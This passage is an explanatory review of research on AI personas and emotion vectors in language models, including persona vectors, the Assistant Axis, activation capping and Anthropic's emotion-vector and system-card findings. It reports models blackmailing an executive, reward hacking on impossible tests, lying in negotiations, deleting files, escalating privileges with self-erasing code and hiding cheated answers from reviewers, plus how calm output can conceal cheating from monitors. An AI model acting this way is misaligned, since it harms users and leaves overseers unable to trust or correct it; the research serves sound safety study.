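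Andreas demonstrated both claims with an imaginary encyclopedia. Type A authors believed one set of statements, type B authors believed another, and type O authors believed everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each article had a single author. Andreas generated 10,000 articles of ten statements each and trained a small network on them without author labels. Of the articles the network then generated, 31% were consistent with type A, 33% with type B, and the rest only with type O. A simple classifier could identify the author's type from the network's internal state early in an article with 98% accuracy. The network as a whole had no consistent beliefs, but when Andreas set its starting state to the average for type A articles, it produced type A statements 89% of the time.

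Real text is much messier than the toy case, as Andreas acknowledges, but product reviews come close to it. In a 2017 experiment that Andreas describes, Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews without the star ratings. One neuron came to track whether the reviewer liked the product, and it predicted whether the rating was favourable with 92% accuracy. Forcing that neuron to a high or low value made the network write praise or complaints.

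In the September 2022 essay *Simulators*, the pseudonymous writer janus argued more broadly that a model like GPT is a simulator, and that the characters and events in its text are "simulacra". Earlier writers on AI risk had debated whether it would be safer to build agents that pursue goals, genies that follow orders or oracles that answer questions. As the blog Astral Codex Ten recounts, janus argued that models like GPT are none of these. The essay compares a model to the laws of physics, which apply equally to people, who have plans, and to rocks, which don't. On this view, a model can produce goal-directed behaviour without having the goal itself.

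Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-play with large language models*, recommended describing chatbots as playing roles, so that people could use everyday psychological words without crediting the model with human characteristics it lacks. Their preprint refines this idea using the game of twenty questions. A person answering the questions chooses an object at the start, but a chatbot need not choose one, and each answer it gives only rules out the objects that don't fit. In the same way, it keeps a set of possible roles open, which the conversation gradually narrows. Role-played behaviour can still be harmful, and Glessmer (2025) quotes their warning that an agent playing a character with a survival instinct could do at least as much harm as a real person under severe threat.

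### What the persona selection model claims

These earlier accounts mostly concern what a model infers from the text in front of it. Marks and colleagues, who say that they claim no originality for the general idea, treat post-training as another source of evidence about the character. Their formal statement has four parts:

1. Pretraining teaches a model a distribution over personas. This distribution contains hypotheses about the Assistant, for instance that it is helpful, rude or manipulative.
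2. Post-training updates the distribution, with training examples as evidence. When an example pairs an input *x* with an output *y*, hypotheses on which the Assistant would answer *x* with *y* gain weight, and hypotheses that predict the opposite lose weight.
3. The result is a posterior distribution over Assistant personas, meaning the weights after this evidence. Because it is still a distribution, chance and the information in a particular conversation continue to affect which persona the model simulates.
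4. The Assistant persona's behaviour is a key determinant of how the AI assistant behaves. To predict the assistant, one should ask what the Assistant would do, according to the trained model's beliefs about that character.

They also caution that the persona may not explain everything an assistant does. Post-training can teach new abilities, such as the exact syntax for calling a tool, which no character in the pretraining text could have known. The Assistant need not be one coherent character across all contexts. For example, a prompt that contains many examples of the Assistant obeying harmful requests gives the model strong evidence that this Assistant obeys them. The model can also drop the character or simulate it badly.

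The second claim affects ordinary design decisions. Suppose a company wants its assistant to keep the system prompt confidential. It could train the assistant to reply that it has no system prompt, or that it cannot disclose the prompt. Both replies keep the prompt confidential, but only a dishonest character would give the first. Marks and colleagues therefore predict that training on that reply would make the Assistant more willing to lie in general.

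### The mixture formula

Marks and colleagues state their model in words. In symbols, it amounts to a mixture:

**P(action | context) = Σ P(persona | context) × P(action | persona, context)**

The sum runs over all personas the model might simulate. P(persona | context) is the weight of a persona given the context, and P(action | persona, context) is the probability that this persona would take the action in that context.

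Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that only two personas are possible. A conscientious assistant has a weight of 0.90 and takes a certain harmful action 1% of the time. A story-like rogue AI has a weight of 0.10 and takes the same action 80% of the time. The probability of harm is 0.90 × 0.01 + 0.10 × 0.80 = 0.089, or 8.9%. Almost all of this comes from the rogue AI, so the total would only fall to 8% if the conscientious assistant never took the action.

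Now suppose that the agent opens an email that is nine times as likely to appear in a story about a rogue AI as in an account of a conscientious assistant's work. Bayes' rule multiplies each persona's weight by how likely the email is under that persona. Since 0.90 × 1 and 0.10 × 9 are equal, both personas now have a weight of 0.50, and the probability of harm rises to 0.50 × 0.01 + 0.50 × 0.80 = 0.405, or 40.5%. It rises only because the email makes the rogue persona more plausible, as each persona's own probability of causing harm stays the same.

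By the same arithmetic, a good test result could be misleading. If post-training had reduced the rogue AI's initial weight to 0.01, the probability of harm would start at 1.8%, but two independent cues of the same strength would raise it to about 37%. A simulated office with an affair, a replacement and a deadline contains several such cues, although they are hardly independent.

A cue can also change how a character behaves without replacing the character, just as a conscientious employee may cut corners before a deadline. So a behavioural script might appear because the situation evokes a different character or because it alters how the same one acts. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in scenarios where the AI had another name, which looked more like a change of character.

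The formula follows from the rules of probability for any set of labels that covers all the cases, including genres or moods, so it is not evidence for the persona account. A commenter on the post by Marks and colleagues made a similar complaint about their examples, arguing that the theory could have explained several of the experiments just as easily if they had come out the other way, and that surprising predictions made in advance would be better evidence. Someone replied with the example of a model trained to use archaic bird names, which then answered other questions as if it lived in the nineteenth century. It is hard to see how the opposite result would have supported the theory. But the complaint is fair in general, because the theory leaves much freedom in deciding which sort of person a behaviour suggests. The theory gains real content if personas correspond to states inside the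 model, those states affect what the model writes, and post-training reuses them.

### Persona vectors

Researchers can look for such states in a model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes at each step. Marks and colleagues cite several recurring patterns that are active both in stories and in the Assistant's own turns. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, a pattern associated with panic was active on descriptions of people panicking and when the model faced a shutdown threat. In Claude Opus 4.5, a pattern for holding back one's true thoughts was active on stories about characters hiding their feelings and when the model failed to reveal something it knew. These examples alone show only correlation, but when researchers added patterns for secrecy or sycophancy to an earlier Claude model's activations, the Assistant became secretive or sycophantic.

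A persona vector is a direction in activation space that corresponds to a character trait. Chen and colleagues introduced the method in 2025, and Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, adapted it to base models. To find the vector for "evil", they prompt a model to write as an evil character and as a harmless one. A second model scores the results, and the researchers keep only coherent text that expresses the intended trait. They average the activations over each set and subtract:

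**v = h̄⁺ − h̄⁻**

Here h̄⁺ is the average for the evil text and h̄⁻ is the average for the harmless text. Steering means adding a multiple of **v** to the activations while the model answers neutral questions, then measuring how much more of the trait appears.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues did this at 17 points in the pretraining of OLMo-3-7B, an open model whose developers published its intermediate versions. They found usable vectors within the first 0.22% of pretraining. These early vectors still steered the final model after all its post-training, although their similarity to their final forms was only about 0.3 on a scale where 1 means the same direction. The effect for the "evil" trait levelled off after about 12 billion tokens, whereas humour had barely emerged by the end. A second open model, Apertus-8B, gave qualitatively similar results.

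This is good evidence that post-training inherits directions for traits instead of creating them. It is weaker evidence about characters, because Moskvoretskii and colleagues define a persona as a behavioural disposition, such as being rude or sycophantic, while a fictional blackmailer also has aims and a way of reading situations. Steering also shows only that a direction can produce a trait when researchers intervene on it, not that the model uses the same direction when it misbehaves unprompted.

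*Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports a compatible result for emotions. Classifiers could detect emotional content in the activations of both base models and their post-trained versions. Post-training changed how the models arranged this information but did not create it.

### The Assistant Axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) mapped whole roles instead of single traits. They prompted three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, to play 275 characters, from consultants and editors to ghosts and hive minds. Each character answered the same 240 questions under five system prompts, which gave 1,200 answers per role. The researchers averaged the activations for each role and looked for the directions along which the roles differed most.

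The main direction was nearly the same in all three models. Evaluators, reviewers and consultants were near one end, and bards, ghosts and other fantastical characters were near the other. The default Assistant was 3% of the way in from the most extreme role at the professional end, but somewhere in the middle on the other main directions. Lu and colleagues then defined the Assistant Axis directly, as the default Assistant's average activation minus the average activation over the roles.

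Steering the models away from the Assistant end made them misidentify themselves. When asked to act as an economist and say where it came from, Qwen normally answered that Alibaba had developed it, but with steering it answered that it was born in São Paulo. Stronger steering often produced mystical, theatrical prose. Steering towards the Assistant end made the models more resistant to prompts that assign them a villainous role. Without steering, those prompts produced harmful answers in 65% to 89% of cases.

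The axis is also present before post-training. In the weaker of two tests of this, Lu and colleagues gave the base version of Gemma the answers that the post-trained version had written, and found that the main directions were nearly identical in the two versions. This shows that the base model can tell those texts apart, but not that it would produce such characters itself. In the other test, they steered base versions of Gemma and Llama along the axis and had them complete openings such as "My job is to". Steering towards the Assistant end produced more speakers who were therapists, consultants or other helpful professionals, and fewer with a religious purpose. The base models had therefore learned something like the Assistant's character from descriptions of helpful people, and post-training added that the Assistant is an AI.

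Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training ties a model only loosely to this character. In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, the models stayed close to the Assistant during coding and writing tasks but drifted away when users discussed emotional troubles or pressed them about their own nature. The latest user message predicted the model's position on the axis fairly well, explaining 53% to 77% of the variation, but hardly predicted how far the model had moved since its previous reply. This fits the mixture formula, in which the present context sets the weights, better than the idea that the character gradually weakens.

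Distance from the Assistant also correlated, though only moderately (0.39 to 0.52), with how often Qwen gave harmful answers when the researchers put it into a role and then made a harmful request. Angels and demons were about equally far from the Assistant, but demons complied more often. The axis is therefore a much better measure of how far a model has moved from its usual character than of which character has replaced it.

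The researchers also tried to prevent the drift. Their method, activation capping, changes an activation *h* only when its component along the axis *v* falls below a chosen minimum *τ*:

*h* ← *h* − *v* · min(⟨*h*, *v*⟩ − *τ*, 0)

Here ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ measures how far *h* points towards the Assistant end. With the best settings, capping reduced harmful answers to role-based attacks by nearly 60% without lowering scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics, instruction-following and emotional intelligence. So the axis is useful for control, at least in these models. However, none of the conversations gave the model tools or a job to do, and an agent can presumably keep a professional tone while blackmailing someone.

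Results of this kind may not carry over in detail from one model to the next. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, measured how much a model's answers shift when one attribute in a persona prompt changes, such as a person's tolerance for risk. They compared seven pairs of small open models before and after post-training. In OLMo-3, the first stage of post-training strengthened the effect in 157 of 171 combinations of attribute and task, but weakened the effect of gender in all three kinds of task. They then used the pattern of changes in one model to predict the changes in another, adjusting only its overall strength. In 40 of 42 attempts, this prediction was less accurate than one made with a single multiplier that ignored the pattern. The personas in this study were closer to survey respondents than to fictional characters, but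 a cue that brings out a character in one model may still do much less in another.

### Conduct that passes from human characters to the Assistant

The internal evidence shows that the Assistant shares machinery with other characters. *Story Imprinting* (2026) tests whether the Assistant can also pick up new behaviour from those characters. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories in which one person helps another with an everyday problem and no AI appears. In 100 of the stories, the person asking for help becomes insulting, and the helper stays friendly but starts to give subtly harmful advice.

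After this training, the Assistant gave harmful advice in 16% of test conversations in which the user became rude, and in none in which the user stayed polite. With rude users, the rate was below 1% for both the original model and a version trained only on the harmless stories. The Assistant had learned this pattern from human characters and repeated it in situations different from those in the stories, while still presenting itself as an AI.

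The Assistant adopted habits much more often from some characters than from others. In another experiment, helpful characters began talking about bees when told not to do something, while dismissive characters talked about crows. The experimenters also swapped the animals to check that neither was easier to learn. The Assistant adopted the helpful characters' habit in about 50% of conversations and the dismissive characters' habit in about 10%. When a system prompt made the Assistant dismissive, the preference reversed, so the model had learned both habits and linked each to a kind of character. The Assistant also picked up habits from helpful characters with mugs and sweatshirts from universities like Yale or MIT 49.6% of the time, compared with 21.7% for otherwise identical characters from less prestigious universities.

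*Story Imprinting* says these results complicate the persona selection model. A story about a helper who talks about bees is no evidence about who the Assistant is, and the pretraining data probably contained no bee-obsessed persona for the language model to select. The paper proposes instead that the behaviour from the stories appears in a chat when the language model's internal state is similar enough to its state at the corresponding point in the stories.

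The two accounts are closer than they seem. In the mixture formula, the stories change what helpful personas do when someone insults them or gives them an order, but not the weights of the personas. Marks and colleagues emphasise the weights, so their account needs to be extended. But these experiments strengthen the central idea that models link behaviour to kinds of character. They also give less reason to hope that a good character guarantees good conduct, because the Assistant adopted the sabotage from characters who were helpful until someone insulted them.

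The size of these effects in ordinary training is uncertain, because the stories were short, artificial and very repetitive. When the experimenters trained a base model on a mixture more like real pretraining data, habits passed to similar characters much less strongly.

### How much does the character explain?

If the Assistant's character explained everything an AI assistant does, developers could make the assistant safe by giving that character safe intentions. Marks and colleagues are unsure whether the character explains everything. In a business simulation, Claude Opus 4.6 was told to maximise profits, and it fixed prices with competitors and lied in negotiations. The researchers describe several possible sources of this goal-directed behaviour, including a ruthless businessperson whom the model was simulating and something in the model that is not a character at all.

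On the operating-system view, the model is a neutral simulation engine and only its characters have goals. Post-training may add minor parts, such as a content filter, but no new source of goals. On the shoggoth view, named after an alien monster from horror fiction, the model has goals of its own and plays the Assistant only while doing so serves those goals. Understanding the character would then give little protection, because the model could abandon it in an unfamiliar situation.

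The router view is intermediate. Post-training might create a simple mechanism that switches between characters to serve some goal, such as keeping users engaged, even if none of the characters has that goal. Marks and colleagues illustrate how this could produce deception even when no character lies. Suppose a model can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. A developer trains it to deny knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to play a dishonest Alice, or it could switch to Bob, whose denial would be honest. Someone who examined only the honesty of each character would miss the switch.

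On the narrative view, the model simulates a whole story in which the Assistant is one character, and the story may turn out badly even if the Assistant doesn't intend it to. Marks and colleagues mention *Breaking Bad*, a television series about a teacher who becomes a drug lord. Of these views, this is the closest to the script reading of the blackmail runs. When a helpful assistant discovers an affair minutes before it is due to be replaced, blackmail is the obvious next scene in the story. The view also implies that testing the Assistant's character in calm conditions would miss the problem.

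The coin-flip experiment is relevant to this dispute but does not settle it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote "heads" in the user's voice 88% of the time when heads led to the task it preferred. Similarly, when Marks and colleagues gave the model the opening of a document with instructions for making a biological weapon, without chat formatting, it always changed the subject. A pure text predictor for which the Assistant was just one well-defined character should do neither.

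The results are still compatible with all three views. On the shoggoth view, the model may have taken on the Assistant's preferences as its own. On the narrative view, it may have learned to predict stories in which events go the Assistant's way. Or the Assistant's traits may have leaked into the model's other characters, which defenders of the operating-system view could accept. Leakage seems the simplest explanation, because the preferences that appeared were the Assistant's own, and a hidden agent would have no particular reason to share them. Outside the chat format, post-trained models usually just continue documents with no sign of a consistent goal, as in the test with the poem about cats. This counts against the stronger versions of the shoggoth view.

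### Whether heavier reinforcement learning will weaken the account

Reinforcement learning can produce goal-directed behaviour without characters. Networks that start from random weights have learned to play chess, shogi and Go at superhuman level without any human games to imitate, so their goal-directed play cannot come from a persona in human text. Marks and colleagues give two reasons to expect that goal-directed behaviour in language models will come from characters instead. The first is that post-training may mostly draw out abilities that a model already has. The second is that a model that can already simulate people pursuing goals can easily satisfy the training objective by adapting one of those simulated people. They compare this to evolution, which turned the same forelimb bones into wings, flippers and hands.

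The evidence for the first reason is mixed. In one study cited by Marks and colleagues, models struggled to learn encryption schemes that were rare in pretraining. In another, small models trained on hard chess puzzles seemed to acquire the skill from scratch. Marks and colleagues expect this reason to become weaker as post-training grows. They are less sure that the other will weaken, since most post-training still rewards things a capable human character might plausibly do. Running hundreds of factories from raw sensor data would be an exception. Text about earlier chatbots also keeps entering the pretraining data, which gives later models an increasingly detailed AI character to build on.

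Their impression is that the account predicted behaviour at least as well in 2025 as before, even though post-training grew substantially that year, but they offer no measurement. Moskvoretskii and colleagues provide a small one for OLMo-3. They found that the final reinforcement-learning stage reduced the effect of persona vectors only marginally, and that most of the reduction came from an earlier stage that trains on preferences between pairs of answers. However, a 7-billion-parameter research model is a poor guide to commercial agents. Persona vectors could also keep working in a model that has other sources of goals.

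Heavy training might also distort the Assistant without replacing it. A commenter on the post by Marks and colleagues cited the scenario *AI 2027*, in which training on long tasks gradually changes a model's concept of honesty until a convenient falsehood no longer counts as a lie, and useful intermediate aims, such as gathering resources, become aims in their own right. The result would still derive from the Assistant but would resemble no character in the pretraining data. Predictions based on how people and fictional machines behave would then fail gradually, probably first in long agentic tasks, where this kind of training is concentrated. The commenter expected the Assistant to persist, but thought that the distinction between the character and the model would become increasingly misleading. One reply noted that a character and a non-character could both seek power or game their evaluations,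 which makes them hard to tell apart from behaviour alone.

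## Desperation inside the model

The persona vectors in the previous section represent lasting traits such as sycophancy, but characters in stories also act on passing emotional states. When an honest clerk steals from the till because a lender is threatening his family, readers find it believable because he is desperate. A model that has learned how people behave in such situations may also have learned a representation of desperation that links the situation to the act. Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic looked for such representations in Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (April 2026) describes emotion vectors, which are directions in the model's internal activity that correspond to emotion concepts such as "happy" or "desperate".

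### How the researchers extracted the vectors

The team started with 171 words for emotions and then took four steps:

1. They asked Sonnet 4.5 to write one-paragraph stories in which a character feels a given emotion. They used the same 100 topics for every emotion and asked for 12 stories per topic, which makes 1,200 stories per emotion and 205,200 in all.
2. They fed the stories back into the model and recorded its activations. For each story, they averaged the activations from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent.
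3. They averaged the results over all the stories for one emotion, then subtracted the average over all the emotions. This removes whatever the stories have in common, such as being short fiction about people.
4. They gave the model emotionally neutral transcripts and found the main directions in which its activations varied there, taking enough of them to account for half of the variation. They then removed those directions from every emotion vector.

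In symbols, the last two steps are

**vₑ = h̄ₑ − h̄**, followed by **vₑ ← vₑ − Σₖ ⟨vₑ, uₖ⟩ uₖ**

Here h̄ₑ is the average activation for emotion *e*, h̄ is the average over all emotions, and each uₖ is one of the neutral directions, scaled to length 1. The researchers remove the neutral directions as a precaution and report that their main findings hold without this step. To read a vector during a task, they measure how far the model's current activation points along it. Steering works as it does with persona vectors.

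The vectors are arranged sensibly, with fear close to anxiety and joy pointing away from sadness. The main axis of variation runs from unpleasant to pleasant emotions, and the order of emotions along it correlates at 0.81 with people's ratings of the 45 emotions covered by an older psychological study. Sofroniew and colleagues don't find this surprising, because a much simpler analysis of the emotion words might show something similar. The arrangement is a check that the extraction worked, but it doesn't show that the model uses the vectors for anything.

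### Meaning or wording

A vector extracted from stories about fear might only detect words like "trembling". To rule this out, the researchers wrote messages that differed only in a number. In one, a user reports taking Tylenol (paracetamol) for back pain, with the dose ranging from 500 to 16,000 milligrams, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic discovers "functional emotions" in Claude that influence its behavior*. As the dose rose to dangerous levels, the "afraid" vector's activity just before the model's reply increased and the "calm" vector's activity decreased.

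In another version, the user feels great, says the pain has gone and asks for help getting more of the drug. Sofroniew and colleagues compared a dose of 1,000 milligrams with one of 8,000. The early layers of the network, which mostly register the words themselves, showed no systematic difference. In later layers, the "terrified" vector was much more active for the larger dose. The user is cheerful in both cases, so the user's mood can't explain the difference. The vector responds to what the dose means, but that meaning could be "this is dangerous" just as well as "this is frightening".

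The vectors are also local. They represent whichever emotion is relevant to the text the model is reading or writing at that point, whether that emotion belongs to the user, a character in a story or the Assistant. The researchers found no lasting signal for the Assistant's mood, although the model can keep track of it by attending to earlier parts of the conversation.

The model's choices between pairs of activities gave a first sign that the vectors influence behaviour. The researchers turned these choices into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. Steering with the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised that activity's rating by 212 points on average, and steering with the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303.

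### Blackmail

For the first case study, the team used the blackmail scenario with the email agent and the executive's affair. They ran it on an early, unreleased version of Sonnet 4.5 because the released version rarely blackmails. According to Anthropic's summary, the "desperate" vector first activated when the model read the executive's pleas to a colleague to keep the affair quiet. It activated again when the model wrote its own response, and peaked as the model reasoned that only seven minutes remained and decided on blackmail. Activity returned to its usual level when the model went back to ordinary emails.

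This shows only that desperation and blackmail occurred together, so the team steered the model to test whether desperation caused the blackmail. Without steering, the model used blackmail in 22% of runs across a set of similar scenarios. Adding desperation raised the rate and adding calm lowered it. The usual figures for these effects come from two later papers. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (Jeong, 2026) gives a rate of 72% with added desperation and zero with added calm. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026) gives the same rates, but attributes the 72% to adding desperation and suppressing calm together. How much adding desperation alone raises the rate is therefore uncertain.

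Unpleasant emotions do not all push the model towards misconduct. Reducing nervousness increased blackmail, perhaps because nervousness had restrained the model. Adding a moderate amount of anger also increased blackmail, but with a large amount the model told the whole company about the affair, which destroyed its leverage.

These results support the script reading of the blackmail experiments. The model used the same vector for the frightened executive and for its own part in the story. Changing the vector's strength changed what the model did next, even though the emails and the assigned goal stayed the same. A planner that only calculated how to protect its goal would have no obvious use for a representation of desperation. But the model might still be planning, with desperation affecting how much risk it accepts.

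### Impossible coding tasks

The second case study concerned reward hacking, which means satisfying the measure of success without doing the intended task. The researchers gave the model programming tasks whose tests it could not pass honestly. In one, it had to write a function that would sum a list of numbers within an impossibly short time limit. Its first solution was correct but too slow. It then found a mathematical property shared by all the lists in the tests and used it to write a shortcut that passed the tests but would fail on other lists. Activation of the "desperate" vector was low at the first attempt, rose after each failure, peaked when the model considered cheating and subsided once the tests passed.

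Steering again changed the rate in the expected directions. *The method actors*, an essay about the study, reports a rise from 5% to nearly 70% with added desperation. Anthropic's summary confirms the direction but gives no percentages, so these numbers are less certain than the 22% for unsteered blackmail. In both case studies, adding desperation and adding calm had opposite effects. Steering could disturb a model so much that it behaves badly whatever the vector means, but that would not explain the opposite effects.

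The tone of the model's output depended on how the researchers produced the cheating. When they subtracted calm, the output included outbursts in capital letters and questions about whether the model was supposed to cheat. Adding desperation increased cheating just as much, but the reasoning sometimes looked composed and methodical.

A supervisor reading an agent's output could reasonably treat panicky language as a warning, but would be wrong to treat calm language as reassuring in the composed runs. Training a model to sound calm could make the problem worse if it removed the outbursts but left the cheating. However, these runs used an artificially added vector, which may separate tone from behaviour more than anything that happens in normal use. Nobody has reported how often a model cheats while sounding calm when its desperation comes from the task itself.

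### Situations instead of emotions

Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, accepts that steering changes behaviour but disputes what the vectors represent. Sofroniew and colleagues favour the view that the model has "functional emotions", internal states that influence its behaviour much as an emotion would influence a person's. Peiris suggests that the model may instead represent features of a situation, such as how tight the constraints are, how many actions remain, whether anyone is watching and whether the consequences are reversible. The model would then do what usually comes next in such a situation. For example, an agent that is running out of options takes extreme measures, and one that has broken a rule while being watched hides it.

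The extraction method could not distinguish between these accounts. Characters in stories about desperation have usually run out of options, so a vector built from those stories will capture the situation along with the feeling. Peiris compares the result to a projection, in which 171 directions chosen by people capture part of a richer structure. The projection would miss anything at right angles to all of them. Steering would still work, because adding desperation would also add some of "no options left", but only through a proxy, and it would fail wherever the emotion or the situation was present without the other.

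Peiris's alternative is close to the definition of a behavioural script, so the dispute is mostly about whether the situation leads to the act through an emotion-like state. On either account, the model could have learned the pattern from human writing.

Peiris treats the model's calm tone while cheating as evidence for the situational account, arguing that if desperation were the cause, more of it should produce visibly desperate behaviour. This is not a strong argument, because people also do desperate things calmly, and a model trained to write like a professional might keep that tone under any pressure. Peiris later cites the same experiment as a case in which desperation steering changed the model's tone but not its behaviour, which is the reverse of what Sofroniew and colleagues found.

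*When emotion descriptors fail*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, questions the labels for another reason. It argues that training pressures have given some emotion vectors functions with no clear human equivalent, such as contributing to reward hacking. The general warning is sensible, but reward hacking is a poor example because people do similar things. Pupils copy answers and managers manipulate sales figures, often when they see no honest way to meet a target, and many texts describe this behaviour.

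### Evidence from Claude Mythos Preview

Most of Peiris's case rests on a later and more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic published the model's system card, a long report on its abilities and safety tests, five days after the emotion paper. The card describes misconduct that arose during training or while the model was doing real coding work for Anthropic's staff, so it is harder to object that a dramatic invented scenario prompted the behaviour. Many of the episodes come from earlier versions of the model that misbehaved more often than the final one.

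In some coding sessions, the model deleted files without being asked, overwrote a colleague's work or altered a live database when the user had only asked a diagnostic question. The researchers cut the transcripts off just before such an action and had the model continue them many times, with and without steering. Surprisingly, steering with vectors for "peaceful" or "relaxed" made the model deliberate less and do more damage, while vectors for frustration or paranoia had the opposite effect. Vectors for personality traits such as "perfectionist" and "cautious" also reduced the damage.

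Transcripts without steering showed the same pattern. On average, pleasant emotion vectors were more active before a destructive action than before a pause for thought in a similar session, and unpleasant ones were less active. Anthropic attributes this to pleasant states pushing the model to act at once and unpleasant ones making it stop and think.

So a vector much like "calm" made one kind of misconduct more common, whereas calm itself had made blackmail and cheating less common in Sonnet 4.5. The comparison is loose because the models and tasks differ, but it still shows that keeping a model calm is not a general remedy. Although a cornered agent may need calm, some worry may be useful when an agent is about to run a deletion command.

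Peiris argues that the situational account explains this more simply. Paranoia is an emotion and perfectionism is a trait, yet both reduce the damage, perhaps because both put the model in a situation that calls for care. In most writing, a capable agent with nothing in its way is in a pleasant situation, even if it goes on to delete a database. This is plausible, but people's emotions also affect different acts differently. A relaxed driver, for example, may be safer in a traffic jam but more likely to miss a warning light. Peiris replies that if any emotion can explain any act, the emotional account becomes hard to refute. The situational account has the same problem when someone names the situation only after seeing what the model did.

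Two episodes of failure look more like the Sonnet 4.5 experiments. In one, the model had to prove an unprovable inequality. Desperation rose as it tried, stayed high while it said it was giving up but kept going, and fell when it settled for a trivial special case. It went over that case 56 times, and desperation spiked again when it briefly doubted that the trick would work. Finally, the "hopeful" and "satisfied" vectors rose as it confidently presented an incorrect proof.

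In the other episode, a software tool returned no output and the model tried 847 times to get an answer from it. Frustration peaked early, while desperation built up slowly as the model tried increasingly unusual workarounds. It wrote "This is getting desperate" in a code comment. Towards the end, the "sorry" vector rose as the model drafted and redrafted an apology. The model's language matched its internal activity here, and Anthropic reports that it frequently did in such cases. This is somewhat reassuring after the composed cheating, but these episodes involved no steering and are little evidence of how often the model's language and internal activity diverge.

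Peiris finds the model's satisfaction over a wrong proof hard to explain as emotion, because the model had achieved nothing. But satisfaction depends on belief, and people are often pleased with proofs that turn out to be wrong. The fall in desperation is better evidence for Peiris's view, because it came when the model's situation changed. The model had found a way to finish but had not yet succeeded. Relief would also come at that moment, so the timing is compatible with both accounts.

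The system card also gives evidence about where the misconduct came from. Researchers took transcripts that led up to various kinds of misconduct and had both the base model and the finished model continue them. The finished model cheated on tasks and did more than the user had asked more often than the base model, but it was slightly less likely to deceive or take destructive actions. Post-training therefore seems to have strengthened the type of cheating that accompanies desperation, even if the association between pressure and cheating began in human text. The comparison is rough because a base model given a transcript that is already going wrong may simply continue the pattern.

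### A test that could separate the accounts

In two further episodes, the model covered up what it had done. In the first, it lacked permission to edit some files, so it found a way to inject code that would run with greater privileges and designed the code to disable itself afterwards. In the second, it accidentally saw the answer to a task in a database and used it, but stated a wider margin of error than it needed so that the result would not look suspicious. It reasoned that the range should look "tight but not implausibly tight".

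Anthropic examined these episodes with two other tools. A sparse autoencoder splits a model's internal activity into many narrow patterns, called features, without anyone choosing the concepts beforehand. An activation verbaliser is a model that describes another model's internal activity in words. Features for concealment, strategic manipulation and avoiding suspicion were active during the cover-ups. In the permissions episode, the verbaliser described something like mounting excitement while the model built the exploit, but its language became purely strategic once the model began to hide the evidence. The system card doesn't report emotion vector readings for either episode.

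Peiris's main test would supply those missing readings by measuring the emotion vectors in the same transcripts. If emotions drive the behaviour, the vectors should stay active during both the building and the hiding. If situations drive it, the vectors should register the excitement and then go flat while the concealment features are strongly active. A second test would apply the sparse autoencoder to the failed tasks to check whether features for reward hacking become active before desperation does. If they become active first, or at the same time, Peiris would regard desperation as a by-product of the situation and not a cause of the cheating.

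For a third comparison, Peiris suggests measuring how closely the concealment features resemble the emotion vectors. This would need no new transcripts. Anthropic had already made the same measurement for a feature for "unsafe and risky code". The closest emotion vectors were "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged", but the similarity was only 0.13 on a scale where 1 means the same direction.

The main test would answer a practical question better than the theoretical one. If the emotion vectors stayed flat, the test would show that an alarm based on them can miss concealment, but not that desperation plays no part in blackmail. If the vectors were active, that would not refute the situational account, because situations usually activate them on that account too. The order in which features appear is also ambiguous, because a model could detect a shortcut early and take it only after becoming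 desperate.

A more decisive experiment would separate emotion from situation in the stories used to build the vectors. Some stories would have calm characters with no options left, and others would have desperate characters who still had several. If steering with desperation alone increased cheating, that would favour the emotional account. If only steering with the lack of options did so, Peiris would be right.

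Amplifying a pattern does not always make the corresponding act more likely, so the results would also need careful interpretation. In one session, the model had searched a computer's memory for login credentials it was not supposed to have. Strengthening the "unsafe and risky code" feature made it stop and refuse, apparently because the feature represented both the idea of the act and its wrongness. Weakening the feature also reduced the searching, but the model then went about the task by ordinary means. In its system card for the later Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that the model still sometimes takes reckless actions and that its internal activity indicates it is aware they are transgressive.

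### Other models

Researchers have found emotion vectors in many other models, but there is much less evidence that these vectors drive misconduct. In *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, Hollowell (2026) repeated the extraction on the base version of Google's Gemma 2 27B, using 205,200 new stories written by Sonnet 4.5. The main axis again ran from unpleasant to pleasant and correlated at 0.72 with human ratings. The second axis matched the intensity of the emotions only under some conditions, so Hollowell does not count that part as replicated.

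Because this model had no post-training, it must have learned the structure in pretraining. But a good part of the structure already existed in the fixed numerical representations of individual words, before the network had processed any context. Hollowell did not test steering. Claude wrote the stories, so the result shows how Gemma represents emotion as Claude describes it.

Steering can change the emotional tone of other models. Before Anthropic's study, Wang and colleagues reported in *Do LLMs "Feel"?* (2025) that it produced the intended emotion in 91% of tests. Jeong steered nine small models, and a separate classifier detected the expected change in 37 of 40 comparisons. But Jeong could not reproduce the map of emotions, because even the vectors for "happy" and "sad" pointed in somewhat similar directions. This may be because, for generated stories, Jeong subtracted the average for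 neutral text, whereas Sofroniew and colleagues subtracted the average over all emotions. With Jeong's baseline, every vector keeps whatever distinguishes emotional text in general from neutral text, which makes the vectors more alike.

The closest attempt to repeat the blackmail experiment is *Gemotions*, an informal project on a compressed version of Google's Gemma 4 31B. The model used blackmail in 86% of 100 runs without steering, 89% with added desperation, 82% with added calm and 91% with calm subtracted. All the changes are in the expected direction, but each is small enough to be chance, and the 86% baseline left little room for an increase. The large effect of desperation on blackmail has therefore still been found only in one unreleased version of one model.

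### Emotion without feeling

Neither account requires the model to feel anything. Sofroniew and colleagues state that functional emotions do not imply subjective experience and may work quite differently from human emotions. Peiris's situations involve only a representation of circumstances that people tend to describe in emotional language, not emotion itself.

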